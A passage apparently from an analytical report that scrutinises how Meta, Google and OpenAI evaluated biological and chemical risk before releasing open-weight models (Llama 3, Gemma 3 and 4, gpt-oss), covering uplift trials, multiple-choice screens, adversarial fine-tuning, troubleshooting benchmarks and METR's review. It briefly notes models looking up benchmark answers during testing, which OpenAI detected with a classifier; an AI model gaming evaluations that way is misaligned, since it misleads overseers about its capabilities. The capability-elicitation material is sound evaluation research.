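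Releasing the weights also lets people build systems that Meta didn't test. They can train the model on specialist material, connect it to better software tools, or have it work on a problem for days. Meta's exercise covered one set of tools in July 2024, and Meta doesn't mention any version with extra training in biology or chemistry. This gap has probably become less important, because anyone who wants an open model today would choose one much stronger than Llama 3. But Meta was judging a permanent release, and it then called the 405B the first open model at the frontier.

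Another argument for low risk doesn't depend on the exercise being precise. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a plan, so even a clear improvement in planning might lead to few additional attacks. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) take this view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the planning studies published by the end of 2024 and found that none of those with an internet comparison had shown a significant increase. They concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack.

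Their review supports Meta's judgement, and Meta said its approach was consistent with research on other strong models. But several small studies that each find no significant effect don't establish that there is no effect. Researchers could learn more by combining the estimates, but they would need each study's effect size and margin of error, and Meta hasn't published either. Peppin and colleagues also say they know of no empirical study connecting the information people get from language models to the later steps of an attack. The idea that those steps would stop most attackers is plausible, and Meta's specialists may well have relied on it, but the exercise didn't test it.

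How much these gaps matter depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic ran its own planning trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 people each, the trial gave participants up to two days, and the version of Claude it tested had its safeguards removed. (The same page lists no trial for Meta, although Meta had described one a year earlier.) Participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without, according to the Amazon-led team's survey of earlier studies. Anthropic added protections because its evaluations meant that it could no longer "confidently rule out" uplift, whereas Meta treated a failure to detect uplift as reassuring.

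The two companies had different results as well as different standards, so Meta might have acted differently if its teams with Llama 3 had done 2.5 times as well as those without it. In April 2024, Meta said it would decide whether to release the largest model's weights only after safety evaluations, but it never said what result would have led it to keep them private. Its later Frontier AI Framework does set thresholds, which depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. To apply that standard to Llama 3, Meta would have needed evidence about whether the model helps people carry out plans as well as write them.

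## What did Google's question sets show about Gemma, and what does the Gemma 4 report say?

Google relied on knowledge tests for Gemma, whereas Meta watched people use Llama 3. Google's published account of the results is very short, at three sentences for Gemma 3.

Google DeepMind writes that it tested Gemma 3's knowledge relevant to biological, radiological and nuclear risks with an internal set of multiple-choice questions. For chemistry, it used closed-ended questions that MacKnight and colleagues developed about chemical hazards. It concludes that Gemma 3's knowledge in these areas "is low" but gives no figures and no comparison model.

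Google also leaves out smaller details that affect how to read a score, such as how many options each question had and whether all four sizes of Gemma 3 did equally badly. It doesn't say whether the models ever declined to answer, which matters because Google tested the instruction-tuned versions, which it had trained to avoid harmful content. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 80% of the rest right will score 40%, which looks like a lack of knowledge.

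Google's report on the previous generation, *Gemma 2* (2024), has nearly the same passage as the Gemma 3 report, with the same kinds of question, the same "low" and no numbers. Yet Google published tables for every other dangerous capability it tested in Gemma 2. Google calls Gemma 2 "much less capable" than Gemini at hacking, and the tables show the difference. On one set of hacking exercises, Gemma 2 27B solved 34 out of 76, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's closed models. On a harder set that Google built itself, Gemma 2 solved 1 out of 13 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 4.

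Secrecy is a poor explanation for the difference, since a total score gives away none of the questions.

Gemma 3n is a 2025 model for phones and similar devices. Its model card, Google's *gemma-3n-E4B-it*, covers child safety, content safety and stereotyping but doesn't mention CBRN knowledge. None of the three releases included a number for CBRN knowledge.

### Why Google uses multiple-choice questions

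Google explains in its report on a later closed model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that the questions cover the type of information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

This is a good argument for using multiple-choice questions as a quick first screen, but it depends on the model needing to have memorised the information. Gemma 3's larger versions can take in 128,000 tokens at once, a few hundred pages of text, so a user could give one a stack of scientific papers and ask it to explain them. A test of what the model remembers doesn't measure how well it would do that.

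Access to outside material can affect a model's score substantially. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives results with and without web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Search raised the largest Gemma 4 model's score from 19.5% to 26.5%, and the next largest model's from 8.7% to 17.2%.

Google doesn't say whether it had a threshold for judging Gemma 3's results. For Gemini, it sets "alert thresholds" well below the level of capability it considers dangerous, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches that level. It doesn't publish the CBRN threshold as a number, but it has said which Gemini models reached it.

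Google has since described these tests more cautiously. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the scores "high-level signals" and treats a low multiple-choice score as only an "indirect signal" that a model is less likely to help someone cause harm. Multiple-choice scores are the only CBRN evidence that Google describes for Gemma 3.

### Did specialists grade any of Gemma's answers?

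Google has used expert-graded questions on Gemini since the first generation of models. *Gemini* (2023) describes asking those models 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Specialists judged the answers on criteria such as how accurate they were and how useful they would be to a non-expert. The report also describes closed-ended tests much like the ones Google later used on Gemma, including more than 360 questions on chemical hazards.

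So Google already had expert-graded questions when it tested Gemma 3, but it doesn't mention using them on Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, and it probably didn't. In the Gemma 3 report, Google says it reserved in-depth assessments for models that might pose a heightened risk, and gives its CBRN tests as an example. It would likely have mentioned expert graders there if it had used them, but the passage describes only closed-ended questions.

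The Gemini 2.5 results show what specialists can add. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every public biology and chemistry benchmark that Google reported. Google still concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level, which it defined as significantly assisting a poorly resourced person with scientific protocols, so that their ability to cause mass casualties rose substantially. It based this on specialists' reading of the open answers. They found some answers "technically precise and potentially actionable", but the model didn't consistently get a user through the most difficult steps. (Google's own open questions for Gemini 2.5 didn't cover chemistry, which it left to outside testers.)

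A multiple-choice score couldn't have settled that, because it doesn't show whether an explanation is complete enough to follow. Whether Gemma 3 needed the same assessment by specialists depends on its score. Google could reasonably skip them if Gemma 3 did little better than guessing, since they would have had almost nothing to assess, but leaving them out was a serious gap if it got half the questions right.

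### How low is "low"?

Multiple-choice scores don't start at zero. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing will get about 25% by guessing. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Writing the score as a percentage *p* and solving for *k* gives a chance-adjusted score:

*k* = (*p* − 25)/75

If Gemma 3 scored 40% on Google's questions, and each had four options, its score adjusted for guessing would be 20%. Whether that is low depends on how specialists do on the same questions. If they score 45%, their adjusted score is 27%, and Gemma 3 is three-quarters of the way from guessing to expert performance. If they score 90%, it is less than a quarter of the way there.

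The formula is only a rough correction, because it treats every answer as either known or a blind guess. A model that could always rule out two of the four options would score 50%, or 33% after adjustment, without being sure of any answer.

Google publishes Gemma's scores on GPQA Diamond, a public set of 198 very hard four-option questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The scores give some idea of how much the models' scientific ability has changed, though the questions aren't about weapons.

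| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Chance-adjusted score | Google's published verdict on CBRN knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3% | 12% | "low" |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.4% | 23% | "low" |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 23.7% | −2% | None |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.4% | 25% | None |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.3% | 79% | None |

An adjusted score of 23% fits Google's conclusion about Gemma 3 fairly well. So does the model's result on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that are not multiple-choice. Gemma 3 27B answered 10.0% correctly, compared with 24.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 44.3% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. A model that gets so few general factual questions right probably did badly on Google's CBRN questions too.

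Gemma 4 31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, but its adjusted score is more than three times as high. Even Gemma 4 E2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B. With 198 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for the raw scores run from about 36% to 49% for Gemma 3 27B and from 79% to 89% for Gemma 4 31B. The choice of questions therefore can't explain this gap, although it might explain the much smaller one between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

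Google publishes only the total score, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from biology and chemistry and how much from physics. Some of the questions may also have leaked into training data. Google filters for this, but it warned in the Gemma 3 report that some risk always remains with public tests.

Gemma 4 also used a "thinking mode", which Gemma 3 lacks, to write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning helps with calculations and with ruling out wrong options, so some of the gain may come from using knowledge better rather than having more of it. A SimpleQA score for Gemma 4 would have helped separate these explanations, but Google doesn't give one. The distinction matters less for judging risk, because anyone who downloads Gemma 4 also gets the thinking mode.

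Google said it tested Gemma 3 on its CBRN questions because the model had improved in science and technology. That reason applies much more strongly to Gemma 4. The GPQA Diamond score rose by 8 points from Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, and by 42 points from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B. These scores don't show how Gemma 4 would do on Google's CBRN questions.

### What the Gemma 4 documents say

Google released the first Gemma 4 models in April 2026 and published the technical report in July. Neither the report's safety section nor the model card, Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-31B*, includes a CBRN finding. Google no longer calls the model's CBRN knowledge low, and doesn't mention asking it any CBRN questions.

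Google also dropped its claim that the release would have a negligible effect on overall risk. It could still have made the same argument, since its report lists six larger open models that ranked above Gemma 4 31B in the chat comparison formerly called Chatbot Arena.

According to both documents, Gemma 4 undergoes the same "rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. The results that follow concern content policy, and Google reports "minimal policy violations" in areas such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, again without figures. Dangerous content includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so some of the test requests may have concerned weapons. But this kind of test measures whether the model produces prohibited content, not how much knowledge it has.

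"The same evaluations" could mean every evaluation Google runs on Gemini, in which case Gemma 4 has had a lot of CBRN testing. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used multiple-choice questions, open questions and outside testers. It also had specialists try to get useful help from the model for each stage of a scenario and compare that help with what the internet alone offered. Google considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices too, though that trial used an older Gemini model.

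The phrase could also refer only to the content-policy tests, and it reads that way in context. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, has a different version of the sentence, in which the models undergo the same "infrastructure security protocols" as Google's proprietary models. Such protocols protect the systems on which a company builds a model, but they don't affect what the model knows.

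Google also says in the technical report that it is upholding the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests Gemini for CBRN capability. It doesn't say what this involved for Gemma 4, and it appears not to have published a separate report on the model under the framework, though it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

It isn't clear which version of the framework Google meant. The Gemma 4 report cites the original 2024 announcement, but Google had revised the policy three times by July 2026, most recently in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google may just not have updated the citation, but different versions can lead to different results. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 built for longer reasoning, reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the dangerous level itself. Google later revised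 the framework to focus on expected real-world harm, and found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold.

### What can a reader infer from the silence?

The missing finding doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised. Google published a short model card soon afterwards, and later published fairly detailed CBRN results for the model. This shows that a company's findings can appear well after the model does, though it doesn't prove that Google had finished testing before the launch.

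Google's omission of the "low" finding for Gemma 4 isn't good evidence of an alarming result either. Google also left the finding out for Gemma 3n, where it would almost certainly have been reassuring, because that model did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond.

Google may think its work on Gemini covers Gemma 4. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Google says it built Gemma 4 from the research behind Gemini 3. When it released Gemma 3, it had already argued that testing a stronger model often gives enough assurance about a weaker one.

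That argument is somewhat persuasive here. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the dangerous level because its answers lacked the necessary detail and mostly saved time, and did not base that conclusion on safeguards against misuse. If Gemma 4 is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro in biology and chemistry, as seems likely, it should be below that level too.

But Google doesn't make this argument in the Gemma 4 report, and the argument has a weak point. Google kept protections in place on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though the model had not reached the alert threshold, and it can't do the same for weights that people have downloaded. Google also doesn't describe training a copy of either model to test what a skilled attacker could train it to do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even if the argument works, it shows only that Gemma 4 is below a dangerous level, not that its knowledge is low.

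Google's finding that Gemma 3 had low chemical and biological knowledge may not apply to Gemma 4, which is far better at science. Google has published nothing since that extends the finding, so its documents give no basis for calling Gemma 4's knowledge in these areas either low or high. Outside researchers can test Gemma 4 themselves because its weights are public, but without Google's internal questions they can't compare it with Gemma 3 on the same test.

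## Do the biology tests show that gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold?

OpenAI published far more about its biology tests of gpt-oss than Google did about its tests of Gemma. OpenAI describes five sets of questions and compares the models' scores on each with those of human specialists. It also tested its adversarially fine-tuned version, because testing only the released model wouldn't show what an attacker could do by retraining it.

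The fine-tuned version beat at least one human baseline on three of the sets, but fell short on the two made up of open questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High capability rests mainly on those two sets. They are good evidence that the model was worse than specialists at this kind of troubleshooting. But OpenAI defines High as the ability to give a novice meaningful help, and the two sets are weaker evidence that the model couldn't do that.

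### The five tests

| Test | Questions | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Open answers, number not stated | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350, multiple-choice | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice, number not stated | 63% (80th-percentile expert) and 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
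| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, short answers | 42% (median expert) and 54% (label disputed) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 protocols with three short-answer questions each | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The long-form questions cover sensitive information about five stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous agents in national security. The language model o1-preview scores the answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI checked its scores with a biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubrics in response, but doesn't report how often the model and the expert agreed.

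Wallace and colleagues call the specialists' 20% baseline "approximate" and don't explain how they obtained it. If specialists earned only a fifth of the marks, the rubrics probably reward more detail than people usually write down. Language models easily produce long, detailed answers, so they may have an advantage that has little to do with expertise.

The released model scored about 0% on these questions because it refused to answer them. OpenAI's statement that the default model is below its thresholds is therefore true for this test but uninformative about the model's biology capability.

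The virology questions, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, are about experiments that have gone wrong. Many involve images, which gpt-oss can't read, so OpenAI also ran text-only versions. Every model beat the human average of 40%. But so did the older and weaker GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The test therefore does little to separate models near the High threshold from models far below it.

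OpenAI also wrote the tacit-knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people usually learn in the lab, and the answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. OpenAI has never published the questions, so they are unlikely to have leaked into training data. However, the questions are multiple choice, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it without one, as a model would have to do for a real user.

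ProtocolQA avoids that problem. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from a public set by the research organisation FutureHouse and removed the answer options. Each question contains a common published protocol with a serious error added, and describes the result of following it. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure, and another model, GPT-4o, grades the answer. The human baseline came from 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience.

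OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench during the gpt-oss work, partly because published protocols may be in a model's training data. Scientists wrote up procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each based on a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52. Twelve other specialists answered one question per protocol, and Wallace and colleagues scored the models on the same 52 questions.

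None of the five is a chemistry test, although the High verdict covers chemical as well as biological capability.

### Why troubleshooting decided the verdict

OpenAI says in the model card that gpt-oss "does not yet meet high indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging tasks". It adds that a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on sight. The second reason is fairly weak, since a user can describe what they see or ask another model to interpret a picture.

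The argument from troubleshooting is stronger. Experiments often fail, and a novice may not know why. If the model can't identify the cause either, the project may stop there, even if the model explained the theory well.

The chance of failure also grows with each fault a novice has to fix. Suppose a novice meets five faults in a row and gets one suggestion from the model for each. If each suggestion has a 35% chance of being right, the novice gets through all five about 0.5% of the time. At 54%, the figure is still under 5%. OpenAI makes a similar argument about protein design in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biology research. Because errors compound across steps, it expects a real change in capability only when success at each step is fairly high, and it proposes 50% as the level of concern for that test.

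But a novice can ask again. If the model offers three different suggestions for each fault, and each has an independent 35% chance of being right, at least one will be right 73% of the time. A novice who could try every suggestion would then get through all five faults about 20% of the time. In practice, a model's suggestions tend to be wrong in the same ways, and each attempt takes time and materials. Even so, a score based on one answer per question may understate how far a patient user could get.

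The choice of baseline matters even more, because a model can be worse than a specialist and still much better than a novice. Suppose novices with the internet could solve 5% of the TroubleshootingBench questions and a model solved 30%. The model would fall below OpenAI's 36.4% mark but still answer six times as many questions correctly as the novices.

OpenAI does not identify any of its baselines as a novice's score, so readers cannot tell how large this gap was. Measuring it would have been much easier than running a laboratory trial, because novices could have answered the same questions at a computer. This would still have tested answers rather than laboratory work, but it would have been closer to the definition of High.

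A score above the specialists' wouldn't have shown that the model was dangerous either. In a reply to *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, an online post about the release of gpt-oss, someone with laboratory experience points out that much bench skill is physical and hard to write down, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample. A model could answer every troubleshooting question correctly and still be unable to correct a novice's technique.

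### Two names for one baseline

OpenAI's documents give conflicting descriptions of the 54% figure for ProtocolQA. The model card calls it the "consensus expert baseline", while Wallace and colleagues call it the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert. The two statistics differed by 17 points on the tacit-knowledge test.

The paper's label is probably the right one. A consensus score uses the most common answer to each question, which is easy to find when the questions are multiple choice. With open answers, someone would first have to decide which differently worded answers count as the same, and OpenAI doesn't describe doing this. However, OpenAI also used "consensus" for the 54% in the ChatGPT agent card, so the word wasn't a one-time mistake.

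Whether gpt-oss failed two tests or three depends on which standard OpenAI uses. It failed both protocol tests either way, but it passed the tacit-knowledge test if the standard is the 80th-percentile expert rather than the consensus. Wallace and colleagues list only the 80% consensus figure for tacit knowledge, which makes the model look further from expert level than the 63% figure does.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, appears to have used the lower standard. It reports that o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR regarded o3 as close to the High threshold, so it considered ProtocolQA especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

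### Should ProtocolQA have counted?

One recommendation from the external reviewers was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI doesn't say who made it. OpenAI declined, replying that the test "provided a unique safety signal" and that removing it would have left a major gap. It told METR that ProtocolQA measures a model's ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. It also considered broader changes to its criteria out of scope for this release.

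ProtocolQA doesn't fully reflect real troubleshooting. Its errors are egregious ones in common procedures, whereas real failures are often subtle and may have several causes at once. The person at the bench may also describe the problem badly. But an imperfect test of an important skill is usually better than none, and the multiple-choice sets don't show whether a model can find a fault without a list of possible answers.

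Keeping ProtocolQA also made it easier for OpenAI to release the model. It was the only one of the four older tests that o3 had failed, so dropping it would have left only tests on which OpenAI's models matched or beat experts. OpenAI would then have had to find other evidence that its models were below High, or accept that they might not be. It may not have kept the test for that reason, since it had used ProtocolQA before gpt-oss and still lists it in the 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model it treats as High.

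TroubleshootingBench makes the dispute less important because every model, including o3, fell short on it too. It also addresses part of the criticism of ProtocolQA by covering subtler errors in unpublished protocols. The two tests use different questions and different expert panels, so together they are better evidence than either one alone. But they share a format, and the results of both depend on how strictly someone grades short answers.

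### How precise were the scores?

The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error on a test score is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For 108 questions and a score near 54%, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way. For 52 questions and a score near 36%, it is about 13 points.

The ProtocolQA result holds despite this uncertainty. OpenAI reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42%. Even if a model scored just under 42%, its interval would reach only about 51%, still below 54%. The models were therefore worse than the better specialists on questions of this kind, though it is less certain that they were all worse than the median specialist.

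The TroubleshootingBench result is less secure. A model needs 19 right answers out of 52 to pass the 36.4% mark. A model with 12 right would be clearly below the mark, since its interval would run up to only about 35%. With 13 right, the interval would just reach the mark. A model with 13 to 18 right answers has therefore failed this test but might pass another one built the same way. Even a model that could solve 42% of such questions in the long run would fail about one time in six.

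These margins may be slightly too wide for comparing a model with people, because the specialists answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would lower both the model's and the specialists' scores.

The mark is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 specialists. If they were a random sample of qualified biologists, there would be about a 91% chance that the true 80th percentile lay between the panel's sixth-best score and its best, and a 7% chance that it lay above the best. In the latter case, the mark would be too low and the models' failure even clearer.

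OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by recruiting more specialists and scoring everyone on all three questions for each protocol. Using all three would give 156 questions and a margin of error of around 7 or 8 points, or somewhat more because questions about the same protocol aren't fully independent.

Small differences between models mean even less. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test, but o3 has the highest score in the model card. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, a difference large enough to reverse a one-point lead. Wallace and colleagues also warn that some of their intervals are several points wide and that their risk estimates are noisy.

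### How fully did OpenAI draw out the model's ability?

OpenAI trained the fine-tuned version to search the web more effectively and gave it biology material from specialists. Early experiments showed that protocol troubleshooting was the skill furthest from expert level, so OpenAI also trained the model to find errors that o3 had inserted into existing protocols. The model still fell short on both protocol tests, which is considerably more informative than a failure by a model without that training.

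OpenAI responds to the worry that attackers might do better by arguing that few could match its "field-leading" training methods. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

This is persuasive about a novice working alone, but novices can download a version that someone more skilled has retrained. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out actors with more resources than it assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. Such a company might have far more laboratory data than OpenAI collected for this study.

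Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their small training sets covered the relevant skills incompletely, and they suggest that results might improve with specialist software, a combination of several models, or a model that chooses the best of many answers. They did test one way of using more computing power on each question, in which several copies of the model answer independently and the most common answer wins, but it didn't raise the tacit-knowledge score. This rules out one simple improvement but is little evidence about the others. OpenAI didn't try this voting method on the two protocol tests, where open-ended answers would make it harder to apply.

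A further uncertainty is that an attacker might gain a lot by restoring biology material missing from gpt-oss's original training data. OpenAI had removed hazardous material and roughly halved some biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the researchers infer that an attacker may not get "quick wins" from further training on biology text.

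That comparison is helpful, but if filtering the data barely affected the model's biological ability, it wasn't much of a safeguard. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, written by an employee of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that the filtering did very little, but allows a 40% chance that it had a big effect. It also calls OpenAI's attempt to draw out the model's biological ability "low/moderate effort", but reasonable for that level of effort.

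OpenAI also had to stop the model from looking up answers, because the published version of a protocol shows the correct step. OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran a classifier to detect cheating, and had people review the flagged cases. This visibly lowered scores. OpenAI originally reported 43% for o3 on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert, but gave a lower result in the ChatGPT agent card after removing more contamination.

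Blocking those sites makes ProtocolQA a better test of reasoning but a less realistic test of how much the model would help a user. Someone with a failed experiment can compare their notes with the published protocol, or have a model that browses do it for them. For common procedures, the score with those sites blocked may therefore understate the help a user would get. TroubleshootingBench doesn't have this problem, because its protocols aren't online.

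### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, an hour to question the researchers who wrote it, and unpublished details about the training data and tests. They first saw results for o4-mini because OpenAI had not yet finished the work on gpt-oss, so they could still influence the main experiments.

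According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. It added the practice in protocol troubleshooting, built TroubleshootingBench, updated the virology test, and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. It kept ProtocolQA against the reviewers' advice and turned down two other urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts on every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. The other was to compare how refusals affected open and closed models.

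METR published its own account in October 2025. It had made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and considered 6 of them highly urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 8 of the 17, including 5 of the highly urgent ones, although METR says OpenAI counted 9. OpenAI implemented 5 of the 7 recommendations about drawing out the model's ability, but only 2 of the 6 about additional tests.

The two accounts are slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and 6 of the 12 marked urgent, the other reviewers made only 5 recommendations but 6 urgent ones. OpenAI and METR presumably grouped or labelled some items differently. The discrepancy is small, but it means "11 of 22" isn't an exact measure of how much OpenAI changed.

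The review was useful. METR recommended further robustness checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of that test had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and retested all the models. The new scores were lower, which supported OpenAI's case that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold, but they were also more accurate.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR says it didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. METR's review is therefore evidence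 that the method improved, but not an outside endorsement of OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold.

METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI decides whether a model is High. It had asked OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it uses a "holistic process" based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them.

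Setting thresholds in advance would protect against a company changing them to suit its results, but only if outsiders can check them. METR suggests that developers could share the thresholds with the public or external reviewers before testing begins, and update them as new tests come in. OpenAI could have done this without revealing any test questions.

### A similar pattern with a different verdict

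OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, 19 days before it released gpt-oss, and chose to treat the agent as High. Yet on the four older tests, the agent's results followed the same pattern as those of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The agent scored above 20% on the long-form questions and above 40% on virology. On tacit knowledge it scored between the two expert baselines, and on ProtocolQA it scored below both.

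So failing ProtocolQA wasn't enough to keep a model out of the High category. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High as a precaution because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and this one was a little better.

OpenAI also had evidence about ChatGPT agent from seven specialists, who each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse. They saw substantial potential for it to help people, mainly graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. SecureBio's staff also found it better than o3 on tasks that required combining many sources. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reports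 an assessment by SecureBio but no similar exercise with specialists.

The two verdicts are consistent. ChatGPT agent had the highest ProtocolQA score of the models OpenAI had tested by then, and SecureBio judged it more capable than o3 in some respects. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed below o3, which OpenAI had classified as below High. If o3 belongs below the High threshold, so does gpt-oss, even though ChatGPT agent might belong above it.

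That argument is more convincing than the comparison with experts, but it leaves little room for error. It relies on gpt-oss scoring just below o3, which was itself close to the threshold, on tests that can't reliably detect differences of a few points. The argument fails if o3 was really above the threshold, and the Redwood researcher put the chance of that at about 35%. The researcher also put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High at about 25%. These are personal guesses based on the published results, but they are reasonable when the evidence is this close to the threshold. Someone replying to the post disagreed, saying that gpt-oss was tuned to do well on benchmarks, made things up too often to be useful, and posed almost no risk.

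OpenAI could classify ChatGPT agent as High and still launch it with filters and monitoring. It couldn't have kept such safeguards on gpt-oss after people downloaded the weights, so classifying that model as High as a precaution would probably have meant not releasing it. OpenAI therefore applied the more lenient standard to the model it couldn't recall. Tse and colleagues recommend the reverse, a stricter standard for open models than for closed ones.

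## Did gpt-oss add biological capability beyond what other open models already offered?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because a model that falls short of OpenAI's High threshold could still be the most capable open model an attacker could download. OpenAI concluded, in two differently worded statements, that it would not.

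OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It added two more Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2, when they came out partway through testing. In the model card, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss no longer moved the frontier significantly, largely because of how far these two models had advanced.

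In the published results, gpt-oss was roughly level with other open models on most tests, but it probably added some capability in laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI had relied on that skill most when it judged the model to be below High.

### Results on OpenAI's own tests

Wallace and colleagues compare the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss with the three rivals on four tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the other open models |
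|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Statistically significantly better than all three |

The released gpt-oss, without the extra biology training, was also significantly better than all three rival models on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, though, at least one of the three scored at or near its level when neither could browse the web.

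These results don't fully support the importance OpenAI gives to the two newcomers. DeepSeek was already level with gpt-oss on the long-form questions. It also seems to have been the closest rival on ProtocolQA, since it is the one Wallace and colleagues name. Neither newcomer matched gpt-oss on TroubleshootingBench. The tacit-knowledge test is the only one where a newcomer, Kimi K2, appears to have changed the result.

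When OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below High, it gave two sets of troubleshooting questions more weight than three other tests on which the model had beaten a human baseline. But it judged the model's effect on the frontier by asking whether a rival came close on "most" tests, counting them all equally. If troubleshooting is what stops a novice, a lead on those questions should count for more than a tie on another test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss led on both troubleshooting sets, narrowly on ProtocolQA and clearly on TroubleshootingBench.

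The lead on TroubleshootingBench was probably a large one, because small differences are rarely significant on a test with 52 questions. Suppose gpt-oss got 16 right. By a simple test that treats the two models' results as independent, a rival would have had to get 7 or fewer right for the difference to be significant. (Comparing the models question by question, or averaging several attempts, would allow a smaller gap to count.)

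However, every model scored below the specialists' 36.4% mark. gpt-oss may have been the best open model at this kind of troubleshooting without being good at it, so OpenAI could reasonably regard the advance as modest. But that is a judgement about how much the lead matters, and the claim that other open models already matched gpt-oss doesn't hold for this test.

### SecureBio's outside tests

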